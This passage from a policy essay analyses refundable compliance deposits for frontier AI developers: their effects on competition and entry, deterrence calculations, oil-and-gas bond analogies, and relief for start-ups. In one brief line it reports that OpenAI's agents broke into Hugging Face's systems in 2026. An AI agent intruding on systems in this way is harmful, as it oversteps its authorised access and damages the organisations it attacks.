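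In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the most capable models tend towards a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Established firms also benefit from already having scarce chips, data and skilled staff, and from the lower cost of making several models in one company. Vipra and Korinek expected quite intense competition among models behind the frontier.

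When Korinek and Vipra wrote their earlier paper, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. A little over a year later, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition in which prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which firms with nearly identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of supplying one more unit.

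The two papers can be reconciled. At such prices, sales can't cover the cost of training, so developers depend on patient investors or on profits from another business. If that funding ends, the weaker developers will have to merge or stop, and the market could become concentrated after years of intense competition.

Customer loyalty also matters. R Street's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that users supply data, which improves the product and attracts more users, and that businesses complain of high switching costs. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that open models can now do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion. That should limit what the leaders can charge, at least for those tasks.

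Competition authorities have worried more about developers' ties to big technology companies. In April 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six firms: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that deals such as Microsoft's with OpenAI could make it harder for developers to switch cloud companies and for rivals to get computing power and engineers.

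These ties have grown. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s $3B Bet On SB Energy Anchors SoftBank Data-Center IPO Push* reports that Nvidia has guaranteed $105 billion of the future value of data-centre capacity meant for OpenAI. Nvidia has also invested in Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Mirendil, and Google also has a stake in Mirendil.

### A flat deposit and a proportional one

A flat deposit is another fixed cost, so it adds to larger firms' advantage. Carrying a $200 million deposit per run costs an incumbent about $18 million and a start-up about $49 million. In the example above, that is 18 cents per customer for the firm with 100 million customers and $4.90 for the smaller firm. The deposit therefore adds about $4.72 per customer to the smaller firm's disadvantage, which was already $90.

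The cash itself is a bigger obstacle than its cost. The table compares the flat deposit with what the new labs have raised.

| Lab | Money raised | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Project Prometheus | $16.2 billion | 1% |
| Safe Superintelligence | $8 billion | 2.5% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | 10% |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | 17% |
| Mirendil | $1.2 billion | 17% |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.2 billion | 17% |
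| AMI Labs | about $1 billion | about 20% |
| Average of The Economist's 29 labs | $0.8 billion | 25% |

The effect of a deposit also depends on when a lab raises money. Mirendil started with $200 million, about the cost of renting chips for one run of 10^26 operations at the upper end of recent prices. It could have paid for the run or the deposit, but not both. After its second funding round it could pay for both, so a flat deposit would have delayed its first frontier run by five months but not prevented it. A lab that failed to raise a second round would never be able to pay for both, and some labs need a frontier model to persuade investors.

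A 5% deposit on chips would rise with a firm's spending on them. A lab that spent half its money on chips would deposit about 2.5% of what it had raised, or roughly $30 million for Mirendil. An incumbent with a gigawatt of computing hardware would deposit $1.5 billion. The start-up would still pay more to finance each dollar of its deposit, but a proportional deposit would hardly change which firms can afford to enter.

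### One step below the frontier

Neither kind of deposit would burden Anthropic, OpenAI or Google enough to make them leave. A deposit would matter most to firms just behind them that want to train larger models.

If a deposit were charged on each training run above 10^26 operations, many of these firms would owe nothing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, about one seventeenth of that threshold. Newer models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters, presumably used more. If legislators lowered the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, a developer at Kimi K2.5's scale would cross it before its compute per run doubled.

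A flat deposit also creates a cliff. A developer that stays just below the threshold deposits nothing, while one that goes slightly over it must deposit $200 million, which could double the cash it needs for the run. Some firms would stay below the threshold and train more efficiently. Efficient developers can build capable models this way, as Anthropic did with most of its 2026 models. The cliff would therefore exclude fewer firms than it seems to, but only because the deposit would miss models that the rules are supposed to cover.

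Over time, the threshold would also cover smaller firms. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually apply to companies that may lack the means to comply. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a run at 10^26 operations that costs $160 million to rent today would cost about $27 million in five years. A flat $200 million deposit would then be more than seven times the price of the run. A deposit per chip would shrink along with the cost of the hardware.

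Critics also warned that California's SB 1047 would concentrate frontier AI among a few developers, and legislators responded by limiting the bill to models that cost at least $100 million to train. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) instead proposes rules for companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, and estimates that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. A deposit triggered by a company's annual spending would exempt most new labs until they grew, but it would also exempt a small lab that found a very cheap way to train a dangerous model.

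### Why entrants might lose out anyway

Even a moderate deposit could favour firms with powerful backers. Nvidia could easily guarantee $200 million for a lab it had invested in, since that is 0.2% of what it has guaranteed for OpenAI's data centres. A lab without such a backer would have to find the cash or look for a backer. The number of developers might stay the same while more of them came to depend on a few chip and cloud companies, an outcome that already worries competition authorities.

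**Incumbents could also shape the rules.** Vipra and Korinek list strategic lobbying among the ways leading developers might keep rivals out, and name regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, as a danger of concentration. A deposit gives incumbents a reason to lobby. Suppose a developer with $65 billion of yearly revenue would lose 1% of it to a new rival. Keeping the rival out is worth $650 million a year in revenue, far more than the cost of carrying a $200 million deposit. The developer could therefore gain substantially by supporting a large flat deposit, even though it would have to pay the deposit too.

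This shows a motive, but not that any developer has acted on it. OpenAI's early calls for regulation don't prove regulatory capture, because a company can support a rule out of self-interest, real concern or both. Similarly, the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic recommends could affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because Anthropic trains more models that the threshold would cover. It could still be harder on small developers, because they can less easily afford the cost.

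A better warning sign would be an incumbent arguing for a flat deposit over a proportional one, or for making its own testing methods the legal standard. Legislators can reduce incumbents' temptation to use the deposit to keep out new firms by making it proportional, because incumbents would then pay the most.

Developers could breach competition law if they set up a deposit scheme themselves. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, has examined Anthropic's proposal for leading developers to coordinate on safety and on the pace of development. He warns that coordination could breach the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements if it restricted innovation or put new entrants at a disadvantage. Carefully structured talks on common safety standards might be legal as long as they didn't impede entry. By that standard, it would be hard to defend a private scheme if incumbents set the deposit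 and cloud companies refused to serve anyone who hadn't paid it.

**Uncertainty might put off investors more than the carrying cost does.** Investors would have to guess how often the regulator takes money from honest firms, how long refunds take and whether the next legislature will raise the amount. A wrongful forfeiture of $200 million would take a sixth of Mirendil's capital and could end its plans for another training run, but it would barely affect Anthropic. Investors in AI labs already tolerate a great deal of uncertainty, though. They gave $23 billion to 29 labs, most of which had nothing to sell, so a small deposit with clear refund rules is unlikely to stop them.

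### What entrants already have to pay

A flat requirement is hardest on the smallest firms, as the Texas bond was on small oil producers, but the smallest AI firms don't train frontier models. A company that builds an app on somebody else's model, or fine-tunes an open one for its customers, would normally stay far below any threshold. A deposit per run could exclude only firms that can raise enough money for training but not for the deposit as well. Few firms would be in that position with a 5% deposit on chips, but a flat $200 million deposit could exclude most of the 29 labs if they tried to train frontier models.

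A refundable deposit may also burden entrants less than other kinds of regulation. For a start-up that buys 32,000 chips for $1.28 billion and has a 25% cost of capital, a 5% deposit that earns no interest would cost about $30 million over five years. Twenty extra compliance staff at $500,000 each a year would cost nearly as much, about $27 million in today's money. If the start-up needed a licence and its chips sat idle for the six months the agency took to grant one, it would lose about $150 million in returns.

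This comparison supports deposits only if a deposit replaces some of the licensing or reporting requirements. A deposit helps enforce rules, but someone still has to write the reports that the rules require. If legislators added a deposit on top of those requirements, entrants would pay for both.

### Would fewer developers be safer?

Some people would welcome fewer frontier developers. One reason, given by Vipra and Korinek, is that competition might push companies to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, while a dominant firm would bear more of the consequences of its own mistakes. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, told WIRED that competition could make it harder to put safety first. But Coxon asked for more coordination between companies and governments, which is different from having fewer companies.

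A simple example shows how having more rivals might lead a developer to take more risk. Suppose the first developer to finish wins the whole market, all developers are equally likely to win if they all run safety tests, and skipping the tests doubles a developer's odds against each rival. Skipping them also creates a chance that the developer's model fails disastrously, which would make winning worth nothing. With one rival, skipping the tests raises the chance of finishing first from 1/2 to 2/3, so a selfish developer would skip them if the chance of disaster were below 25%. With nine rivals, skipping them raises the chance from 1/10 to 2/11, and the developer would accept a risk of disaster of up to 45%.

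Most of that change comes from the first few rivals. Going from one developer to two raises the acceptable risk from zero to 25%, but going from five to six raises it only from 40% to about 42%. If this is roughly right, a deposit that kept out a sixth developer would do almost nothing to slow a race among the other five. A deposit would help much only if it created a near-monopoly, and even a very large deposit wouldn't force out Google or OpenAI.

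Ease of oversight is a stronger argument for having few developers. Ball says that frontier development is relatively easy for regulators to follow, even without a huge expansion of the state's abilities, because so few firms do it. Inspectors who know five companies well can probably learn more than inspectors who visit fifty once a year. But the United States has only five to ten such firms, so keeping out one or two more would save inspectors little work.

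Ball proposes several competing private oversight bodies under government supervision, rather than control of AI by a few firms. He notes that people with very different politics have argued against giving any group absolute control over something so powerful, and he thinks no group could achieve it anyway.

Korinek and Vipra's 2024 paper gives the most direct argument against concentration. If AI systems could one day do any intellectual work, the companies controlling them might gain unprecedented economic and political power, which competition policy would help to check. This scenario is hypothetical, and they call the most ambitious forecasts speculative. A government could also abuse concentration, because three companies are easier to pressure than ten, especially when the government holds their deposits.

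Concentration could also create safety problems. Vipra and Korinek warn of systemic risk if much of the economy relies on one model or a few. A serious flaw in a model that every bank uses would affect all of them at once. If the banks were divided equally among five models, a flaw in one would affect only a fifth of them, though any of the five could have a flaw. With fewer developers, customers worried about safety also have fewer alternatives, which weakens the market pressure on developers to make their models safe. Vipra and Korinek therefore recommend regulating dominant developers somewhat like public utilities, with required standards for safety and reliability.

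There is little evidence on whether competition makes developers safer, but the dispute over open-weight models provides a concrete case. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can help to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that overstated, because attackers change tactics faster than a hospital can update its defences, and he opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities. The case shows that open models can be useful, but one successful defence can't establish whether they prevent more harm than they cause.

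Open models also weaken the argument for keeping out new firms to make oversight easier. If an American deposit kept out a domestic start-up, some of its potential customers would probably use Chinese open-weight models instead. The regulator would then have one fewer developer to inspect but would know less about which models those customers were using. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risks but reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

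## How large should the deposit be, and should new firms pay less?

The deposit must be at least g/p, where g is the gain from a violation and p is the chance of losing the deposit, or it won't deter the violation. It also must not cost more to carry than a viable new firm can afford, or it will keep out firms that would have followed the rules. For some rules, no amount meets both conditions.

### Setting the limits against each other

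Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by breaking a rule and p is 0.25. The deposit then has to be $2 billion. If the regulator holds all of it for two years and pays no interest, carrying it costs about $285 million for a developer with an 8% cost of capital and $720 million for a start-up at 25%. If better inspections raise p to 0.8, the deposit falls to $625 million and the two costs fall to about $89 million and $225 million.

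How much a new firm can bear is a matter of judgement. For a start-up that spends $1.28 billion on 32,000 chips, a carrying cost of $115 million, or around 9% of the chips' price, would be a serious burden. Carrying a deposit for two years at 25% a year costs 36% of its value, so a deposit of $319 million would impose that burden. The start-up would also have to find the $319 million in cash, which is a quarter of its chip budget.

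The table gives the smallest deposit that deters each gain, followed by what the start-up would pay to carry it.

| Gain from violating | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $200 million, costing $72 million | $100 million, costing $36 million | $63 million, costing $23 million |
| $100 million | $400 million, costing $144 million | $200 million, costing $72 million | $125 million, costing $45 million |
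| $200 million | $800 million, costing $288 million | $400 million, costing $144 million | $250 million, costing $90 million |
| $500 million | $2 billion, costing $720 million | $1 billion, costing $360 million | $625 million, costing $225 million |

With a limit of $115 million, the start-up can afford every deposit in the first row, two in the second, one in the third and none in the last. Let c be the carrying cost as a share of the deposit, and K the most the new firm can pay. A deposit can satisfy both limits only if g/p ≤ K/c, so p must be at least cg/K. For a gain of $100 million, p must be at least 31%, and for $200 million, at least 63%. For gains above $319 million, no deposit works even if the regulator catches every violation.

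Better detection, raising p from 0.25 to 0.8, would therefore save five incumbents and one start-up a total of nearly $1.5 billion over the two years. The government would lose about half of this because it would no longer have free use of such large deposits. The net gain would still be more than $700 million, so the regulator could spend a few hundred million on inspections, charge the developers for them and leave everyone better off.

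The regulator won't know p exactly, and a deposit based on its average value can be too small. If p is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, a regulator using the average of 0.5 would set a deposit of $1 billion for the $500 million gain. But if p is actually 0.25, the deposit needs to be $2 billion.

### What else a violator would lose

The deposit can be smaller if a violator would also face other losses, such as fines the regulator could collect, lost customers, or a ban on further training runs. If those losses total L, the condition becomes p(D + L) ≥ g, so the deposit only has to be g/p − L. With a gain of $500 million, a p of 0.8 and other losses of $400 million, the deposit falls from $625 million to $225 million. The start-up would pay $81 million to carry the smaller deposit, which is within its limit.

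*Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D*, given on behalf of an association of independent producers, used this argument against a proposal for larger oil and gas bonds in New Mexico. An operator that abandons a well can lose its permits and its reputation, which matter far more to many operators than the bond, so Arscott thinks the best bond is often smaller than the cost of plugging the well. He points out that operators have done about 95% of the plugging and clean-up in New Mexico and the state has done the rest, but that figure leaves out the wells that nobody has plugged.

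As he acknowledges, the argument works best for large operators, which have the most future business to lose. Applied to AI, it is a reason to require smaller deposits from incumbents. A promising new lab may also have a lot to lose from a ban on training, since training models is its whole business, but a lab about to run out of money has little to lose.

The other losses also count only if regulators are willing to impose them. *Too Liable To Regulate*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how Pennsylvania let Diversified, a company with many unproductive wells, commit to plugging just 50 a year. At that rate, plugging its wells in the state would take about 740 years. Regulators may have agreed because they knew the company might be unable to pay for more. A government that wants more competition in AI might be equally reluctant to shut down a promising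 start-up. Taking money it already holds would be easier, though according to Arscott, New Mexico has rarely pursued even that.

Governments may also set bonds low to protect their revenue. Yang and Davis (2021), in *Why don't environmental bonds fully cover reclamation costs?*, show that a government trying to maximise its revenue may reasonably ask for less than the full cost of cleaning up a site, because large bonds can discourage the extraction that brings in the revenue. A country that wants AI companies' taxes and investment could set a small deposit for the same reason, though this wouldn't make the deposit any better at deterring violations.

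### What to base the amount on

The next table compares five ways to set the deposit for two developers that each plan a run of 10^26 operations. The start-up owns 32,000 chips and has no revenue. The incumbent owns 100,000 chips and has $65 billion in yearly revenue. All the rates are illustrative, and p is one half in the methods that use it.

| Basis | Rule | Start-up | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
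| Gain from violating | g/p | $60 million | $400 million |
| Expected harm | Harm added by the violation, divided by p | $200 million | $200 million |
| Chip cost | 5% of the price | $64 million | $200 million |
| Training computation | $2 million per 10^24 operations | $200 million | $200 million |
| Revenue | 0.5% of yearly revenue | $0 | $325 million |

Only the first basis follows directly from the deterrence condition, but it requires the regulator to estimate the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose the rule requires a safety test that costs $10 million and delays release by three weeks. If the new model would raise the incumbent's revenue by 5%, the delay costs it about $190 million in sales, so it could gain up to $200 million by skipping the test. The start-up has no sales to lose, but its investors would wait three weeks longer for a return on $1.28 billion of chips. At 25% a year,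 that wait costs nearly $20 million, so the start-up would gain about $30 million by skipping the test. Auditors can check the price of a test and the time it takes, but the value of an earlier release is partly guesswork, and developers have an incentive to understate it.

A deposit based on **expected harm** is meant instead to deter developers from skipping a test unless they would gain more than the harm this adds. For example, if skipping the test adds $100 million to the expected harm from accidents, a $200 million deposit makes a developer skip it only when the developer would gain more than $100 million. This makes sense for rules that are occasionally worth breaking. But nobody can yet estimate with any confidence how much harm a particular AI test prevents, so a deposit calculated this way would look more precise than it is.

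The other three bases are easier to measure. **Chip cost** grows with a firm's spending and needs no forecast, although a developer with efficient methods would pay only a small deposit for a powerful model.

Basing the deposit on **training computation** fits rules that already use a compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes limits on the scale of training, which inspectors would verify by tracking chips and checking how developers use them. A regulator with those powers could set the deposit by the number of operations. But estimates of a run's size are rough. For 32,000 H100s running for 92 days, the deposit would be roughly $150 million if the chips achieved 30% of their peak speed and roughly $250 million if they achieved 50%.

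Revenue is the easiest basis for the deposit to audit, and it rises with the incumbent's potential gain from releasing early. But a start-up without sales would pay nothing, and a company like Google would pay mostly for businesses unrelated to training.

The best compromise is probably to use training computation to determine who owes a deposit and the estimated gain to set the amount. The regulator could publish a schedule of gains for each rule, grouping developers into a few size classes, so that it wouldn't have to argue with every firm about its private forecasts.

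Whatever the deposit is based on, it shouldn't jump at a threshold. In Arscott's example from the New Mexico proposal, an operator with ten wells, one of them inactive, would need $400,000 in bonds. If one more well declined to "marginal" status, over 15% of its wells would be marginal or inactive, and it would have to post $150,000 for every well, or $1.5 million in total. He expects operators to plug wells early or refuse to buy them so that they stay under the 15% threshold.

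Income tax avoids this problem by applying each higher rate only to the income above a threshold, and a deposit could do the same. At $2 million for each 10^24 operations beyond the first 10^25, a run of 1.1 × 10^25 would need a deposit of $2 million, and a run of 10^26 would need $180 million. A developer would then have little reason to stop just short of the threshold.

### How fixed amounts go stale

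If a rule sets a deposit in dollars and nobody updates it, inflation erodes its value, as happened with US federal oil and gas bonds. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land to drillers, used to require at least $10,000 for one lease, or $25,000 for all of an operator's leases in a state. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026), these minimums dated from 1960 and 1951, respectively. Adjusted for inflation, the $10,000 minimum would have been almost $109,000 by 2025.

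Wells also became deeper and more expensive to plug. The bureau puts the average cost of plugging a well and restoring the site at $71,000, but in 2019 it held $2,122 in bonds per well. An operator with 100 wells in a state could post the same $25,000 as one with ten.

The bureau could require more than the minimum, but 82% of its bonds were still at the minimum. In 2024 it raised the minimums to $150,000 per lease and $500,000 per state, the first increase in over 60 years, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM ensures fair taxpayer return, strengthens accountability for oil and gas operations*. The new statewide minimum is just enough to clean up the seven wells covered by the median bond, but the average statewide bond covers 66 wells, which would cost nearly $4.7 million to clean up.

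Two years later, the Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), published in June, proposes returning the minimums to $10,000 and $25,000. The bureau argues that many small operators can't get larger bonds at a reasonable price because sureties charge them high premiums and demand collateral. It concedes that lower minimums could weaken operators' incentive to clean up, but expects to manage this by reviewing each bond at least every five years and raising the amount for risky operators. It has tightened these reviews, but its record of leaving most bonds at the minimum gives reason to doubt that they will be enough.

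The public comment period closed on August 24, and the bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. The higher minimums therefore still apply, but operators with existing statewide bonds have until June 22, 2027 to comply, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*.

New Mexico, by contrast, has raised the bonds it requires on state-owned land. KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026) reports a new minimum of $150,000 from September, the first increase in 40 years, with higher amounts for companies with a record of violations. The previous bonds, of $10,000 to $25,000, could cover hundreds of wells. Industry groups dispute the office's authority to raise the requirements, so the office has asked a court to confirm it.

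Deposit amounts set for AI would go out of date much faster. Inflation took 65 years to cut the value of the $10,000 bond by nine tenths. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, it falls by nine tenths in less than seven years, so a flat deposit quickly becomes harder on new firms. The same deposit also becomes too small for the leading firms. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about sevenfold since investors made many of the loans for its data centres, so releasing a model a week early could now be worth about seven times as much to the company.

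Legislators should therefore write a formula into the law and require the regulator to recalculate the deposit amounts, perhaps every six months, using current prices, revenues and inspection results. If the regulator does nothing, the amounts should adjust automatically, because federal bond amounts went out of date through inaction. The law should also state clearly that the regulator may change the amounts, to avoid a dispute like New Mexico's. To give investors some certainty, changes could apply only to deposits for new training runs.

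### Forms of relief

Labour economists have long studied bonds as a way to stop workers from shirking. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991; journal version 1993) draws on that research to examine three limits of bonds for polluters: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions.

The moral hazard with AI deposits is that a regulator might take an honest firm's money because the regulator can keep it. Legal limits on penalties matter less, since a statute can authorise larger penalties than a private contract can. Relief for new firms is mainly meant to help those that lack cash.

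The table applies six kinds of relief to the $625 million deposit from the first example. It assumes that p is 0.8, that the start-up's cost of capital is 25%, and that a creditor could collect $150 million of the start-up's own money.

| Relief | Start-up's cost over two years | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| None | $225 million | $500 million |
| Exemption | $0 | None |
| Half the deposit for a good record | $113 million | $250 million to $473 million |
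| 4.75% interest on the deposit | $182 million | $500 million |
| Surety bond at 3% a year, no collateral | $34 million | $120 million |
| Deposit shared by five start-ups | $45 million | $120 million |
| Public loan for the whole deposit at 4.75% | $43 million | $120 million |

An exemption removes the deposit's deterrent effect, so it makes sense only where a violation could do little damage. *OHGOOD* suggests exempting low-risk chip owners, identified by the type of chip, the number bought and information about the buyer. The seller would still record the sale, so investigators could trace the chips if they were later used in a dangerous training run. An exemption for all new firms would be harder to justify, because a new firm can train a dangerous model.

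Lower deposits for developers with a good record weaken deterrence less than the smaller deposit alone would suggest, because a violator also loses the discount. If the start-up expects to keep making two-year deposits for the next ten years, the lost discount is worth about $279 million today. Together with the $312.5 million deposit, this deters gains of up to $473 million. But a firm planning its last run has no future discounts to lose, so its deposit deters gains of only up to $250 million.

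The bigger problem is that a new firm has no record. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, describes federal rules that let operators of oil and gas injection wells cover many wells with one small bond only if they had a spotless record and more than five years in the business. A similar rule for AI would mostly help incumbents, unless new developers could build a record on smaller runs.

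Paying interest on the deposit keeps the deterrent intact and spares honest firms an unnecessary cost. But at 4.75%, it saves the incumbent $53 million and the start-up only $43 million, so it doesn't help new firms catch up.

A surety bond is much cheaper if the surety doesn't ask for collateral. Boyd found that environmental bonds in the 1990s mostly cost 1% to 3% of their value a year. Those bonds were often for a few million dollars and covered obligations whose cost was roughly known, so a surety would probably charge a new AI developer more or demand collateral. The surety would also try to recover its money from a developer that broke a rule, but a start-up with $150 million can't repay more than that. With p at 0.8, the bond therefore deters only violations that would gain the start-up less than $120 million. The surety might make up for some of this lost deterrence by watching the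 start-up closely.

Boyd thinks that fears about the availability of bonds and insurance are usually exaggerated. When the United States required ships to show that they could pay for oil spills, critics predicted that maritime trade would stop. Trade continued, and premiums came to $70 million a year, compared with $450 million in the worst forecast. But Boyd wrote before the Texas bond took effect, after which many small oil producers left. He also cites a government survey in which 44% of firms that tried to buy pollution insurance between 1982 and 1991 were refused at least once. He blames much of this on laws that made firms liable for old pollution, which insurers couldn't predict. AI rules that name their tests should be easier to cover than vague ones, which might put off sureties in the same way.

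Relying on sureties also concentrates risk. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, one company backs about 70% of the bonds for cleaning up coal mines in West Virginia. If one surety backed most AI developers and failed, the regulator would lose most of its security at once.

With a shared deposit, five start-ups could each pay $125 million into a $625 million fund, all of which the regulator could take if one of them broke a rule. The violator would owe the other four $500 million but have only $25 million left to pay them. This would give the start-ups a strong reason to inspect each other's work, as members of a mutual insurer would. But they are also competitors and may not want to open their laboratories to each other. An honest start-up could also lose $125 million because of a firm it couldn't control.

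A public loan for the whole deposit turns the deposit back into a fine. The government lends the start-up $625 million and immediately takes the money back as a deposit, so no cash changes hands, but the start-up owes $625 million if it breaks a rule. This brings back the original problem that the start-up can't pay the fine. If the loan covers only part of the deposit, the rest still deters violations, provided that the start-up pays that share in cash.

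Boyd warns against public money for similar reasons. Many states used fuel taxes to finance funds that helped petrol stations meet their obligations for leaking underground tanks. The taxes didn't depend on how safe each station was, so they gave owners no reason to reduce their risks, and the cheap public cover drove out private insurers. Boyd makes an exception for temporary support to deal with damage that predates a new rule. The closest equivalent in AI would be a short-term loan to a developer that had already started a training run when the deposit became law.

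### Should new firms pay less?

The case against a discount is that new firms are the most likely to be unable to pay a fine. Suppose the regulator can also impose a fine of $1 billion, and halves the $625 million deposit for everyone. An incumbent that breaks the rule still expects to lose far more than $500 million, because it can pay the fine. A start-up with $30 million left after paying its deposit expects to lose about $274 million, so it gains by breaking the rule. The discount therefore does harm only when it goes to the start-up, which is also the only one of the two that can't easily afford the full deposit.

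A new firm often has less to gain from a violation, and charging it a smaller deposit for that reason doesn't weaken its incentive to comply. In the example of the three-week test, the new firm needed a deposit of $60 million and the incumbent needed $400 million. *OHGOOD* suggests scaling penalties to a company's resources, with warning letters for small firms, but resources are a poor guide to what a company would gain. A start-up with three months of cash left might save itself by releasing a model early, so its gain could be as large as the value of the whole company.

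A developer that is short of cash can't pay a bigger deposit, so the regulator needs to watch it more closely instead. Federal oil regulators ask for more money in a similar situation. Once over half of an operator's wells are idle, the Bureau of Land Management requires a bond for the operator's full liability, even though the operator may struggle to pay for one. An AI regulator could instead send more inspectors when a developer's cash falls below, say, six months of spending.

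New firms could also accept more inspection in return for a smaller deposit. If a start-up gave auditors continuous access to its logs and models, and this raised p from 0.25 to 0.8, its deposit could fall from $2 billion to $625 million without making violations any more attractive. Incumbents could have the same choice, but new firms would gain more from it because their capital costs more. This trade is the best form of relief where it is available, but it works less well for rules that depend on experts' opinions, such as a requirement that risk assessments be adequate.

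A government might accept a few more violations to have more competitors. Troy Shelley, a Republican state legislator in Utah, described the same dilemma for oil in Utah Public Radio's *Lower oil and gas bonds on federal land could cost taxpayers billions* (2026). He wants small producers to be able to enter the industry but doesn't want the public to pay when they fail. A discount for new firms seems reasonable for a violation such as a late entry in the chip register, because the public has little to lose. The public could lose a great deal from a secret training run, so the benefit of one more developer would have to be very large to justify the risk.

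Shogren and colleagues also consider ways to discourage shirking without requiring workers to pay in advance. An employer can pay more than the going wage, as in Becker and Stigler's model, or increase pay with length of service. A government could similarly offer new developers time on public supercomputers and withdraw it if they broke the rules. If a start-up expected to receive $100 million of computing time over the next few years, losing it would add that amount to L, so its deposit could be $100 million smaller. The public would pay for the computing time, including for start-ups that would have obeyed the rules anyway.
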